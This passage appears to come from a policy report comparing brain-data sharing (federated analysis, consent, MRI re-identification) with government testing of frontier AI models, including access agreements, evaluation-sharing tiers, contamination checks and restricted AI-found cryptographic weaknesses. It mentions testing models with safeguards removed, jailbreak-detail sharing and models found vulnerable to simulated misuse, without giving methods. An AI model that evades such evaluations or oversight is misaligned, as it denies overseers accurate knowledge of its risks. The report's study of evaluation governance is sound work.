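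This calculation assumes that all three sites are estimating the same underlying effect. Their results vary no more than we would expect by chance, which is consistent with that assumption, but a test with only three sites could easily miss a real difference. If the coordinator expects the effect to vary between populations, they can use a model that allows for this, which usually gives a wider interval.

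The EBRAINS Medical Informatics Platform, which began in the Human Brain Project, automates much of this work for hospitals. Each hospital installs the software on its own server and converts its records to a common list of variables. A researcher chooses the variables and an analysis on a website. The platform then runs the analysis inside each hospital and returns only the combined result.

For some questions, the answer is exactly what a pooled file would give. If one hospital has 40 patients whose ages add up to 2,600 years, and another has 60 whose ages add up to 3,300, the average age is 5,900 divided by 100, or 59. Neither hospital has to reveal any patient's age. More complicated models take several rounds. In each round, every hospital calculates how the current model should change to fit its own patients better, and the platform adds up these changes and sends back an improved model.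 The rounds continue until the model barely changes.

Summaries can still expose people in small groups. If only one patient matches a query, the average is that patient's own value, so the platform blocks results from very small groups. With that precaution, summaries usually face fewer restrictions than individual records. NIH's draft defines effect sizes and standard errors from genetic studies as summary results, and NIH said it may issue guidance listing such results among the data that typically need no access controls.

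In the Kenyan example, federated analysis would keep the scan in Nairobi, and the German laboratory would send its script there. The woman's privacy would be better protected, and Kenya would keep control of the scan as a security asset. But Kenya could still miss out on the benefits if the Germans chose the question, wrote the paper and developed the diagnostic tool. An Indigenous community would gain authority only if it could approve or refuse the scripts itself, and the hospital that runs the server might not allow that.

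### What is lost when nobody can see the records

Federated analysis makes errors harder to find. Suppose site C accidentally swapped its codes for patients and healthy people and reported an effect of −0.10 instead of 0.10. The pooled effect would fall from 0.167 to 0.078, but the pooled standard error would still be 0.067, because it depends only on the precision of the sites' estimates. A standard test for differences between sites would give a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a coordinator who relied on the test might miss a mistake that someone with access to the records could find in minutes.

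Other problems may not show up in the summaries. If the same patients attended two hospitals, the study would count them twice and overstate its precision. A few extreme measurements at one site could look like a modest difference in all its patients. Sites can guard against this by also sending charts of how their measurements are distributed, but the coordinator has to anticipate the problem to know to ask for them.

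New questions also take longer to answer without pooled records. A researcher with pooled records can check in an afternoon whether an effect is stronger in older women. In a study like ENIGMA's, the coordinator has to write a new script and wait for every site to run it, and some sites may have lost the staff who know the data. The Medical Informatics Platform is faster because the hospitals' servers are already connected, but researchers can use it to study only the variables in its common list.

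Better software is also harder to adopt in a federated study. The International Brain Laboratory could reprocess existing recordings because it had the raw voltages. A federated study could do the same only if every site had kept its original scans and ran the new program in the same way. Federation most hinders exploratory work, such as looking through individual scans for a pattern nobody has yet thought to measure.

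Consortia can recover some of the checking they lose when data stay at each site. Before the real analysis, each site can run the analysis script on a small artificial dataset with a known answer, which would catch many software faults. This test would not catch swapped patient codes in the site's own files. To find those, an outside scientist could visit and check a random sample of records on the hospital's own computers, so that the data never leave the building.

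## Control over AI models, test sets and findings

In AI testing, developers, institutes and security agencies each control something the others want. Developers hold the weights of the strongest models and decide who may use those models before release. Institutes hold test sets on dangerous subjects, such as making weapons or attacking computer networks. Security agencies increasingly claim a say over the findings.

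### Access agreements in 2026

The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Under the new agreements, it can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Reducing safeguards helps testers elicit a model's full capabilities, because a model that refuses questions about nerve agents may still be able to answer them.

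The institute has also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The terms of access can therefore change when the administration changes.

Outsiders can see only part of the American system for testing AI models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

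Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also signed a White House accord. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

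Britain's access to models is voluntary too, and it depends partly on the US government. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum that let their institutes share researchers and information, as *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported.

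The administration then reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Developers may again give Britain early access, but the episode showed that an institute can lose that access within weeks, even with expert staff and a close ally.

It is also unclear who receives information from the American institute. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A foreign government that lends the institute a sensitive test set would want to know whether this informal reporting covers the test set.

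### A proposal for the British and American institutes

When the Network began, its members promised to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what is appropriate. An institute would first ask whether the information could include a company's proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. It would share the information if the answer to both questions was no. Otherwise, it would withhold the information from the Network for now, though it might share it with one trusted ally. It would judge unclear cases individually.

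| Tier | Information | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident | share with the Network |
| "Gray area" | early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results shared after a model's release | decide case by case |
| "High trust" | test results shared before release; access to unreleased models; weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | do not share with the Network |

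Sharing the "no brainers" carries little risk because they contain few secrets. Common standards also spare companies from facing different demands in each country, and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Software such as Inspect lets institutes with few staff begin testing sooner.

The "gray area" contains information that could help both testers and attackers. A detailed evaluation method may explain how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A forecast that the next model will be good at a certain kind of attack could give criminals a reason to steal it. A full account of results could also expose a developer's confidential information, though a brief summary may be harmless.

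Thurnherr's main concern with "high trust" information is the relationship with developers. If a company fears that test results will reach its competitors before release, it may stop cooperating with an institute that cannot compel it. Thieves could also use a detailed report of a break-in to learn how to steal a model's weights.

Thurnherr acknowledges that these categories are broad and that the advice depends on conditions that may change. If institutes gained the legal power to demand information, for example, they would have less need to keep companies' goodwill. Sharing can also cause problems even when nothing leaks, because institutes that all adopt the same methods may repeat the same mistakes.

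The proposal has a serious drawback for the Network's other members. If a model has a dangerous new ability, a country outside the small group of trusted allies may learn of it only on release day, when its citizens can already use the model. Thurnherr also treated Britain and the United States as similarly well placed to obtain information from companies, but the events of September 2026 showed that the same caution can be applied to Britain.

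### The Canadian case for openness

In July 2026 Canada's industry department, ISED, published the Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper recommends that evaluators be open by default. They should publish the main details that they should record under the Network's best practice document, along with any relationship they have with the developer.

They should withhold details only when disclosure could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. The decision also depends on the audience:

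- The public should be able to understand and assess the result, without receiving instructions that would help someone misuse a model.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more sensitive material under controls.
- The developer may need the full details of a weakness in order to fix it.

An evaluator with a set of questions and answers about making a chemical weapon could keep the set private but publish how experts wrote and checked the questions, along with a few harmless invented examples. Readers could then judge whether the test was sensible, but not rerun it.

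ISED also recommends keeping part of every test set private to check for contamination. For example, an institute could randomly divide 300 questions, publishing 200 and withholding 100. If a later model scored 85% on the published questions and 70% on the withheld ones, the gap would suggest contamination.

```
Published questions:   √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025
Withheld questions:    √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046
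Difference:            √(0.025² + 0.046²)   = 0.052, or 5.2 points
```

The 15-point gap is about 2.9 times its standard error. If both groups were equally new to the model, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 240 tests, so contamination is a likely explanation. If the institute had withheld only 20 questions, the standard error would be about 10.5 points and the same gap would be weak evidence. Even with a large withheld group, a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, which might raise both scores and hide the contamination. ISED therefore advises withholding a large proportion, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

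Thurnherr and Canada's ISED agree about most standards and software, but differ most over attack methods. ISED suggests that evaluators could securely send the details of a successful jailbreak to Network members, while Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. Companies' trade secrets are central to Thurnherr's proposal, but ISED does not give them as a reason for withholding information. This may be because ISED was writing for evaluators of every kind, while Thurnherr was writing for two institutes that rely on developers for access.

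Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, have discussed three levels of disclosure for biology tests: public, trusted experts only, and private. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. When nobody is sure whether a result is dangerous, the Forum's default therefore favours secrecy, while ISED's favours publication. Caution is easier to defend in biology than in most subjects, but it also suits companies that would rather not publish unflattering results.

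### Cooperation between rivals

The Network's members are mostly allies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what rival countries such as the United States and China could safely work on together. Thurnherr is a co-author, so the two papers are not fully independent.

They consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They judge that two areas are easier than the others:

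- **Verification mechanisms** are technical ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Both sides can limit the check to a claim they already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much.

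Shared infrastructure is harder for rivals to cooperate on because it has many uses. A rival could use a joint computing cluster to build weapons, or hide a back door in shared software. Evaluations can reveal elicitation techniques that also make a model more capable, and a rival can use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its progress towards that ability. Bucknall and colleagues still see room for cooperation on both infrastructure and evaluations, for example on evaluation software or on tests for false and biased content.

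The strongest objection is that cooperation may be easy in some areas because little is at stake there. Neither side learns much from a protocol that records common knowledge. Verification becomes valuable when countries want to check compliance with a real limit on AI, but inspectors may then need to enter data centres, where they could learn about chips and security systems. A rival that helped design the verification method might build in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues raise both dangers and suggest developing verification methods in the open, with rewards for people who find flaws. They do not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area.

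They also warn that governments and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests, so even cooperation on protocols can become a contest. For example, the American institute has a duty to seek dominance in international standards.

The ranking still helps governments decide where to begin. A common incident definition, for instance, would let countries compare reports without exchanging secrets. But governments would need to weigh the benefits separately before deciding where to put most of their effort. Allies also face different risks. The Network began with evaluations and shared software, which rank among the harder areas, but it mostly used open-weight models and public test sets.

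### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Sometimes the result of a test is itself dangerous. In July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both results, neither of which affected systems in use.

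On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about later, more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

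Weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

In the joint statement, the companies defend testing models for such abilities before release and endorse the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. They do not mention a pause. Two days later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. The NSA is considering rules that would let it see findings first and require security clearances for sensitive research. It may also limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, according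 to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

Some secrecy is justified because nobody can withdraw a published attack and organisations need time to replace their encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. But other countries use the same encryption and need to know how urgently to replace it. Two companies separately found weaknesses in it, so researchers elsewhere may find them too. If only American officials know the details, other governments must rely on those officials' advice.

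How much outsiders can check depends on the kind of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if an attack recovers a key within hours, anyone can check it by running the code. A foreign institute could check such an attack without learning the method, by creating a new key and challenging the company to break it. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster may still be too slow to demonstrate. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts must make sure that the proven statement matches the claim.

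The December findings may be hard to demonstrate in full. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Researchers might be able to show a weakness on smaller keys, but outsiders would still have to judge whether the method works on full-size keys.

Cryptography is an extreme case, because the finding is most of what an attacker needs. A score for how often a model resists jailbreaking in Japanese is much less useful to an attacker. The cryptography case therefore supports strict control of some findings but is weak evidence for keeping all test results secret.

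### Moving the test or opening the model

Suppose the British institute has 300 secret questions about dangerous viruses, and an American company has an unreleased model. The institute can send the questions to the company, or the company can give the institute access to the model.

| | The institute sends its test | The company opens its model |
|---|---|---|
| What the institute must trust the company to do | run the right model, elicit its best performance, report all results and keep the questions out of training | provide the model it plans to release and, if the model runs on company servers, not collect the questions |
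| What the company must trust the institute to do | keep the results confidential and interpret them fairly | protect its access or its copy of the weights, and keep any weaknesses it finds private |
| What outsiders cannot check | whether the company tested the released model and tried hard enough | whether the institute's questions, prompts and grading were sound |

Remote access creates risks for both the institute and the company. The weights stay on the company's servers, but every test question passes through those servers, where the company could see it. The institute can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company must then hand over the weights, its most valuable asset. If the company has removed the model's safeguards for the test, anyone who stole the weights could also get help that the public version would refuse to give.

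*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works well only if developers and evaluators can both protect their secrets, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private. Such a system could run the test questions on the model and release only the score, but both sides would still have to trust its hardware and software.

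Federated analysis of brain scans resembles sending the test to the model. The hospital's scans are private, but the script sent from outside is not, so the hospital can read every line before running it. In AI tests on dangerous subjects, however, both the model and the questions are secret, so AI institutes can't solve the problem just by copying the brain consortia's method.

An external auditor could see both the test questions and the model. But under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, so outsiders would need to know who chose the auditor, what it could examine and whether it could publish an unfavourable result.

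AI labs can trust each other more easily with models that are already public. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic evaluated GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

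A company is somewhat credible when it publishes a result that favours its competitor. But neither company had to show the other an unreleased model, so the exercise is poor evidence that competitors would do so. It also came too late to influence the decision to release those models.

### What the Network will probably share

Members of the Network will probably share methods and summary results widely but keep dangerous test questions and full access to unreleased models within one country or between two trusted governments. This is an inference from the access disputes, the cryptography case and the history of brain research. Thurnherr recommends a similar division but does not forecast it.

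Nobody can take back a copied file, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. A developer or institute that shares sensitive material bears much of this risk, while the benefits go mostly to others. Methods and summaries usually reveal much less. ENIGMA's hospitals, for example, share scripts and averages but keep their scans. Summaries of AI tests can be more sensitive than these averages, because an attacker may learn where to look from even a brief result. Institutes will therefore probably publish less about dangerous abilities than brain scientists do about the hippocampus.

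The Network's work so far fits this pattern. Its first best practice document is about methods, and the United States stayed out of the third joint exercise even though members used the US version of a test set. There is also some evidence against the pattern. The Canadian institute is willing to consider sending jailbreak details to other members, and the White House apparently dropped its request about British testing within weeks. But the second example involves two close allies, and the prediction is that sensitive access will continue between such allies.

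The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, all ten members could use a shared collection of current test questions on dangerous subjects, or if leading developers routinely gave most members access to unreleased models on similar terms. A single exchange during an emergency would not refute it. The prediction would also be wrong if members stopped sharing even methods and summary scores.

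## Consent to the sharing of data

Laboratories that want to share brain scans need either consent from the people they scan or another legal basis for using the data. They usually have to ask for consent at the time of the scan, before anyone knows what later researchers will want.

### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Suppose a laboratory scans volunteers to study how memory changes with age. With specific consent, each volunteer agrees to that study only. With broad consent, volunteers agree to future research uses that are not yet specified, such as later studies in neuroscience. With dynamic consent, the laboratory contacts the volunteers again whenever someone plans a new project, and they accept or refuse it.

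Dynamic consent gives volunteers the most control over later uses, but the laboratory must keep their contact details for years, and some volunteers will stop answering. It also works poorly for an open archive, because the laboratory does not know who plans to use the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts both broad and dynamic consent in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under the draft, a broad consent form must name an area of research, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, because "scientific research" alone is too vague. Researchers should also publish details of each new project, so that participants can decide whether to withdraw, and should consider safeguards such as an independent review body or a time limit. In one of the board's examples,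 hospitals collect patients' data for research for five years and then ask for consent again. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

### Consent to take part and consent to use the data

A volunteer for a brain scan in Lyon may give two kinds of consent on the same day. The laboratory needs her consent to take part before it scans her, to protect her dignity and bodily integrity. Her consent to the use of her data is one of several legal grounds the GDPR allows for storing and analysing the scan. One form can include both requests if she can clearly tell them apart, but consent that an ethics committee accepts does not always meet the GDPR's requirements.

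Instead of consent, a university may rely on a law that gives it the task of doing research in the public interest. It would still need participants' agreement to the scan, but not their consent to each use of the data. INCF's training lesson *Sharing brain imaging data in Europe* takes this view and adds that researchers should still inform participants.

Bajada and Sant (2025), in *GDPR v. Open Neuroimaging*, argue that public interest is often the only workable legal ground for open sharing, because consent under the GDPR must be specific. But this ground depends on national laws, which differ between EU countries and sometimes don't exist. The board's later draft weakens their objection to broad consent, at least for research within a named area. The draft helps less with open archives, because a laboratory that lets anyone download a scan cannot ensure that every user stays within that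 area.

### The Open Brain Consent forms

Since 2014 the Open Brain Consent project has collected and written model forms that laboratories can adapt. The edition for the EU has translations into 12 languages. It covers only the use of data, and the participant agrees to the study itself on a separate form. From Open Brain Consent's *Ultimate consent form*, a participant learns that:

- researchers may use her scans, test results, medical history, age and gender in future projects in medical and cognitive neuroscience
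- the laboratory will replace her name with a code and may remove her face from the images, but someone with a scan from her medical records could still link the data to her
- the laboratory has no plan to delete the data, though it will review from time to time whether to keep them
- scientists outside the EU may receive the coded data under a user agreement
- she can withdraw at any time, but nobody can remove her data from copies already shared with other institutions

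The consent form describes withdrawal candidly but data transfers less carefully. It says a user agreement will protect the participant's privacy "at an equal level" outside the EU, but a contract can only require that protection, not guarantee it.

The template also treats data sharing as part of participating in a study. Since 2023, Canadian research policy has required, with few exceptions, that participants be given a separate choice about unspecified future uses of their data. Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute* that the template no longer fits that policy.

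Some researchers feared that a separate question would encourage people to refuse. Addis and colleagues checked the records of 33 studies at their institute in Toronto and found that 98.35% of the 2,912 participants had agreed, with a rate of at least 90% in every study. The rate did not differ significantly by whether participants had to opt in, opt out or answer yes or no. These people had already volunteered for research at one institute, and the general public may be less willing.

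Even a few refusals can leave a shared dataset incomplete, which would prevent outsiders from reproducing the published result exactly. If each participant independently had a 98.35% chance of agreeing, a study of 30 people would have a 61% chance of being able to share everyone's data, and a study of 100 people only a 19% chance. Addis and colleagues warn that some researchers may leave the people who refused out of the analysis so that it matches the shared data, which wastes those participants' time.

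### Identifying people from head scans

An MRI scan of the head records the shape of the face as well as the brain. Software can rebuild the face from the scan and compare it with photographs. In a 2009 study, only 40% of volunteers could match photographs to rebuilt faces better than chance. In 2012, face-recognition software matched 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans.

In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 people who had recently had an MRI scan. A commercial program from Microsoft matched 70 of them (83%) to the right scan using the photographs. In *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (2021), the same group reported a rate of 97% with newer software and 157 people.

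Many laboratories remove the face from a scan before they share it. The usual programs align the scan with a template, find the face and blank it out, but they sometimes leave parts such as the eyes. After three popular programs had removed the faces, the software still matched 3% to 10% of the scans. Filling the gap with an average face raised the match rates to 28% to 38%.

An attacker no longer needs a commercial product to match a scan to a person if the face in the scan is intact. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used free software to match up to 59% of 182 people to their scans.

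In all these tests, the software chose among fewer than 200 people, each of whom had a scan in the collection. A stranger who finds a scan online may have to search a whole city. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) simulated this harder search in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*. They represented each imaginary person by 1,000 random numbers, made a second copy with added noise, and had a program find the closest match. They set the noise so that the program did about as well among 157 people as the real software had done in 2021. Then they enlarged the population, using figures for the Pittsburgh area.

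| Possible matches | Correct, face removed | Correct, average face added |
|---|---|---|
| 157 people, as in the 2021 test | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25–29) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 (women aged 25–29) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 (women aged 20–49) | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 (adults aged 20–49) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Opponents of NIH's draft policy on access to human data have used such low figures to argue that it goes too far. Mariam Aly, a neuroimaging researcher at Berkeley, told The Transmitter that it "seems like a reaction to a problem that doesn't exist".

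The low figures assume that the attacker doesn't know who took part in the study. A colleague or relative who knows that someone took part in a study of 157 people has only 157 scans to search, so the rates in the top row apply. Schwarz and colleagues designed their 2021 test around this kind of attacker. The simulation also used random numbers in place of real faces. Real datasets often give exact ages, which would narrow the search. The simulation's results are good evidence that strangers would rarely identify people from scans without faces, but they provide little evidence about attackers who know who took part.

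Even the low estimates assume that laboratories remove the face from scans. A large American study of Alzheimer's disease tested four programs on 183 scans before adopting one that replaces each person's face with an average face. According to *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*, the study's experts preferred this program mainly because it left the brain unaltered in every image.

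The brain itself also varies enough between people for software to recognise two scans of the same person. But an attacker needs a second scan with a name attached to learn who that person is. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, rated these two risks separately for 34 types of brain data. They judged that between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions.

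These ratings are the opinions of small panels, with four to seven people in each final discussion. Many of the experts, including Jwa, who led the simulation, work with shared data. The panels considered only brains without visible abnormalities, and left out the ages, diagnoses and other details that usually accompany a scan. Those details can compromise privacy on their own. If everyone in a dataset has schizophrenia, anyone who knows that a neighbour took part also knows the neighbour's diagnosis.

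### Matching protection to risk

Identification does more harm when the data reveal more about the person. *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data* (Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues, *Brain*, 2026) proposes sorting datasets into lower-, medium- and higher-risk categories, based on the likelihood that someone could link the data to a person or a vulnerable group and the sensitivity of what current science could infer from the data. It suggests safeguards for each category, including limits on access, different approaches to consent, and rules on use.

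Under this scheme, the Lyon scans would probably carry a lower risk if the laboratory removed the faces and gave only broad age groups, and a higher risk if it added genome sequences and psychiatric diagnoses. A dataset from a small community could also need strong protection because sharing it might harm the group, even if nobody could identify an individual.

Stronger safeguards make data less useful to scientists and slower to obtain. Researchers who receive only participants' age groups cannot study changes from year to year, and access reviews take time. Hendriks and colleagues therefore argue against treating all brain data alike. One of them, John Ngai, directs the US BRAIN Initiative, a sign of interest from a major funder.

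The categories in any such scheme can go out of date. Scans that looked fairly safe in 2012 looked much less safe by 2021. An archive can move a dataset to a higher category, but it cannot recover the copies that people downloaded under the old one. For data that could become much more revealing, it is safer to start with controlled access and relax the rules later.

### When a participant withdraws after publication

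Suppose the Lyon laboratory relies on broad consent and puts its scans in an open archive. Two years later, after people in 40 countries have downloaded them, one volunteer withdraws.

The laboratory must stop any use of her data that depends on her consent. Its earlier work remains lawful, so it does not have to retract a published result. Unless it has another legal ground for keeping the scan, the laboratory must delete or anonymise it and confirm this to her. The EDPB notes an exception to the right to erasure when deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, but losing one scan in 30 would rarely do that.

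The archive can then publish a new version with 29 participants, but anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see whose record was removed.

The downloaded copies are harder to deal with. An open archive may have no record of who has them. A controlled archive has a list of approved users and can require them to delete the scan, though it cannot search their computers. A European university that relies on public interest as its legal basis may be entitled to keep using its copy. A laboratory outside Europe may have to delete the scan only if it agreed to do so in a contract.

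In practice, withdrawal stops further distribution but leaves many existing copies in place. Bajada and Sant consider the GDPR's right to revoke consent fundamentally incompatible with open sharing. The warning in the Open Brain Consent form doesn't remove this legal problem, because explaining the limits of withdrawal doesn't make it more effective. The warning still matters ethically, because it tells volunteers before the scan that publication is permanent.

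Laboratories can make withdrawal more effective by waiting several months before they release data and by keeping riskier datasets in controlled archives. Neither measure would help much if a participant changed her mind after ten years.

### Who has to consent in AI testing

The Network's 2025 exercises mostly avoided the problem of users' consent by relying on public test sets and simulated tools. But such tests may miss what people actually ask and how they phrase it, so institutes have reason to want real conversations.

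A user's conversation with a chatbot can include their name, employer or illness. Removing the name may not make the conversation anonymous, because the remaining details can still identify the user. Users also write about other people. A man who asks for advice about his sister's depression cannot consent on her behalf.

European law would not necessarily require a developer to ask every user again. Under the board's draft, research counts as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The developer would still need a legal ground, and the work would have to be genuine research. Health information would need explicit consent or a specific law, unless users had clearly chosen to make it public. Typing it into a private chat does not count as making it public. In the United States, the rules for federally funded research generally require no further consent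 if researchers cannot readily identify the people in the data. A European institute could therefore break the law by using a test set that an American institute may lawfully build.

Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do harm. They need human participants, whose position is close to that of volunteers in brain research. Suppose 100 biology students try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, half of them with a chatbot. The transcripts would show which students came closest to succeeding, and a leak could damage their careers or attract criminals to them.

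The students should know before they start whether the transcripts could go to the chatbot's developer, a foreign institute or a security agency. The American institute's draft on measuring uplift is still open for comment, so other members have time to propose common wording on consent.

**Experts who write or grade tests.** A chemist who writes test questions is usually a contractor, not a research participant. The contract settles payment, ownership, credit and secrecy, and it should also cover whether other institutes may use the questions. The chemist's identity may need protection too, because a public list of people who write questions about nerve agents would help anyone looking for that knowledge. The Canadian institute advises publishing how experts wrote and checked a private test set, but this does not require naming them. Graders need similar terms, because people may be less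 willing to grade if institutes publish their disagreements under their names.

### A developer's permission is a different thing

Institutes also ask developers for permission to test their models, and people sometimes call this consent. A developer's permission deserves less protection than a person's consent, for three reasons.

A person's consent protects dignity, bodily integrity and private life, so a government should not force a healthy person into a scanner just because the data would be useful. A developer's consent mainly protects trade secrets and income. These are legitimate interests, but a government can weigh them against public safety and compensate the company for a loss.

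Consent also protects people from more powerful organisations. The EDPB tells researchers not to rely on consent if they doubt that a person in a weak position, such as a prisoner, can freely refuse. A large AI company negotiating with an institute that has no power to compel it is in a strong position and can freely refuse.

Finally, an unsafe model mostly endangers people outside the company that developed it. A developer that refuses a test may leave millions of users unaware of a fault, which is a greater harm than losing one volunteer's brain scan. The developer also has a motive to refuse when it expects a bad result.

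A developer does not have the same claim to refuse as a research participant, but there are good objections to overriding its refusal. A test may expose the model's weights to theft, and companies forced to cooperate may do only the minimum. These are reasons for secure testing and careful law. The difference between developers and participants is smaller when research uses people's data rather than their bodies, because European law already allows some research on personal data without consent.

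A developer's permission to share conversations cannot replace the users' permission. If a developer lets an institute use 10,000 conversations, the developer gives up only its own claims to them, and the users' claims remain.

### What cannot be recalled

Nobody can withdraw a brain scan or a test question once it is published, but the possible harm falls on different parties. A scan can harm the person it came from, who cannot replace their brain, and the harm may grow as software improves. When a test question leaks into training data, the institute loses a measuring tool, but it can write another question if it has the money and the experts.

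This suggests that institutes can take more risks with ordinary questions than archives can with scans. The two exceptions are questions about weapons with instructions hidden in them, which may help an attacker for years, and questions copied from real conversations, which can expose their authors as permanently as a scan can expose the person scanned.

### Asking at the start

If an institute's agreements don't cover later sharing when it collects data, it probably won't be able to share that data afterwards. Brain archives already work this way. CONP (2021), a Canadian platform for open neuroscience, advises laboratories not to upload data if their consent forms left out any of its required terms. It offers a procedure for reviewing older datasets and refers laboratories that are still unsure to an ethics board. Canadian researchers may also have to go back to participants who never agreed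 to reuse and ask for their consent.

Going back to participants to ask for consent is expensive, and some can no longer be reached. Suppose an institute runs an uplift study with 200 volunteers. If it asked about sharing at the start and they agreed at the Toronto rate, it could share data from about 197 of them. If it asked five years later, reached only 60% of them and got the same rate of agreement, it could share data from about 118. The people it reached might also differ from the rest, for example because they had stayed at the same university.

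This prediction about AI is inferred from brain research. It applies most strongly to transcripts that identify people and to questions under restrictive contracts. It is weaker where the law allows reuse without new consent, as European and American rules sometimes do. The prediction would be wrong if institutes whose agreements had not mentioned sharing regularly shared identifiable transcripts or privately commissioned questions with other members, without going back to the contributors for consent or relying on a law that made consent unnecessary.

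## Paying for upkeep after the first grant

Even when every participant has agreed to share data, the data stay useful only while somebody maintains them. Standards need updates when laboratories buy new instruments, archives need storage and staff, and programs break when the software they depend on changes. Research funders are less willing to pay for this work than for something new.

### Why funders prefer to build

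A successful standard stays in use after the grants that funded it end. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's scheme for spreading its tools to more laboratories, for example, makes awards that last at most five years and can be renewed once. After that, the maintainers must persuade another committee to pay for something that already exists. Committees usually want new results, and routine maintenance produces few of them.

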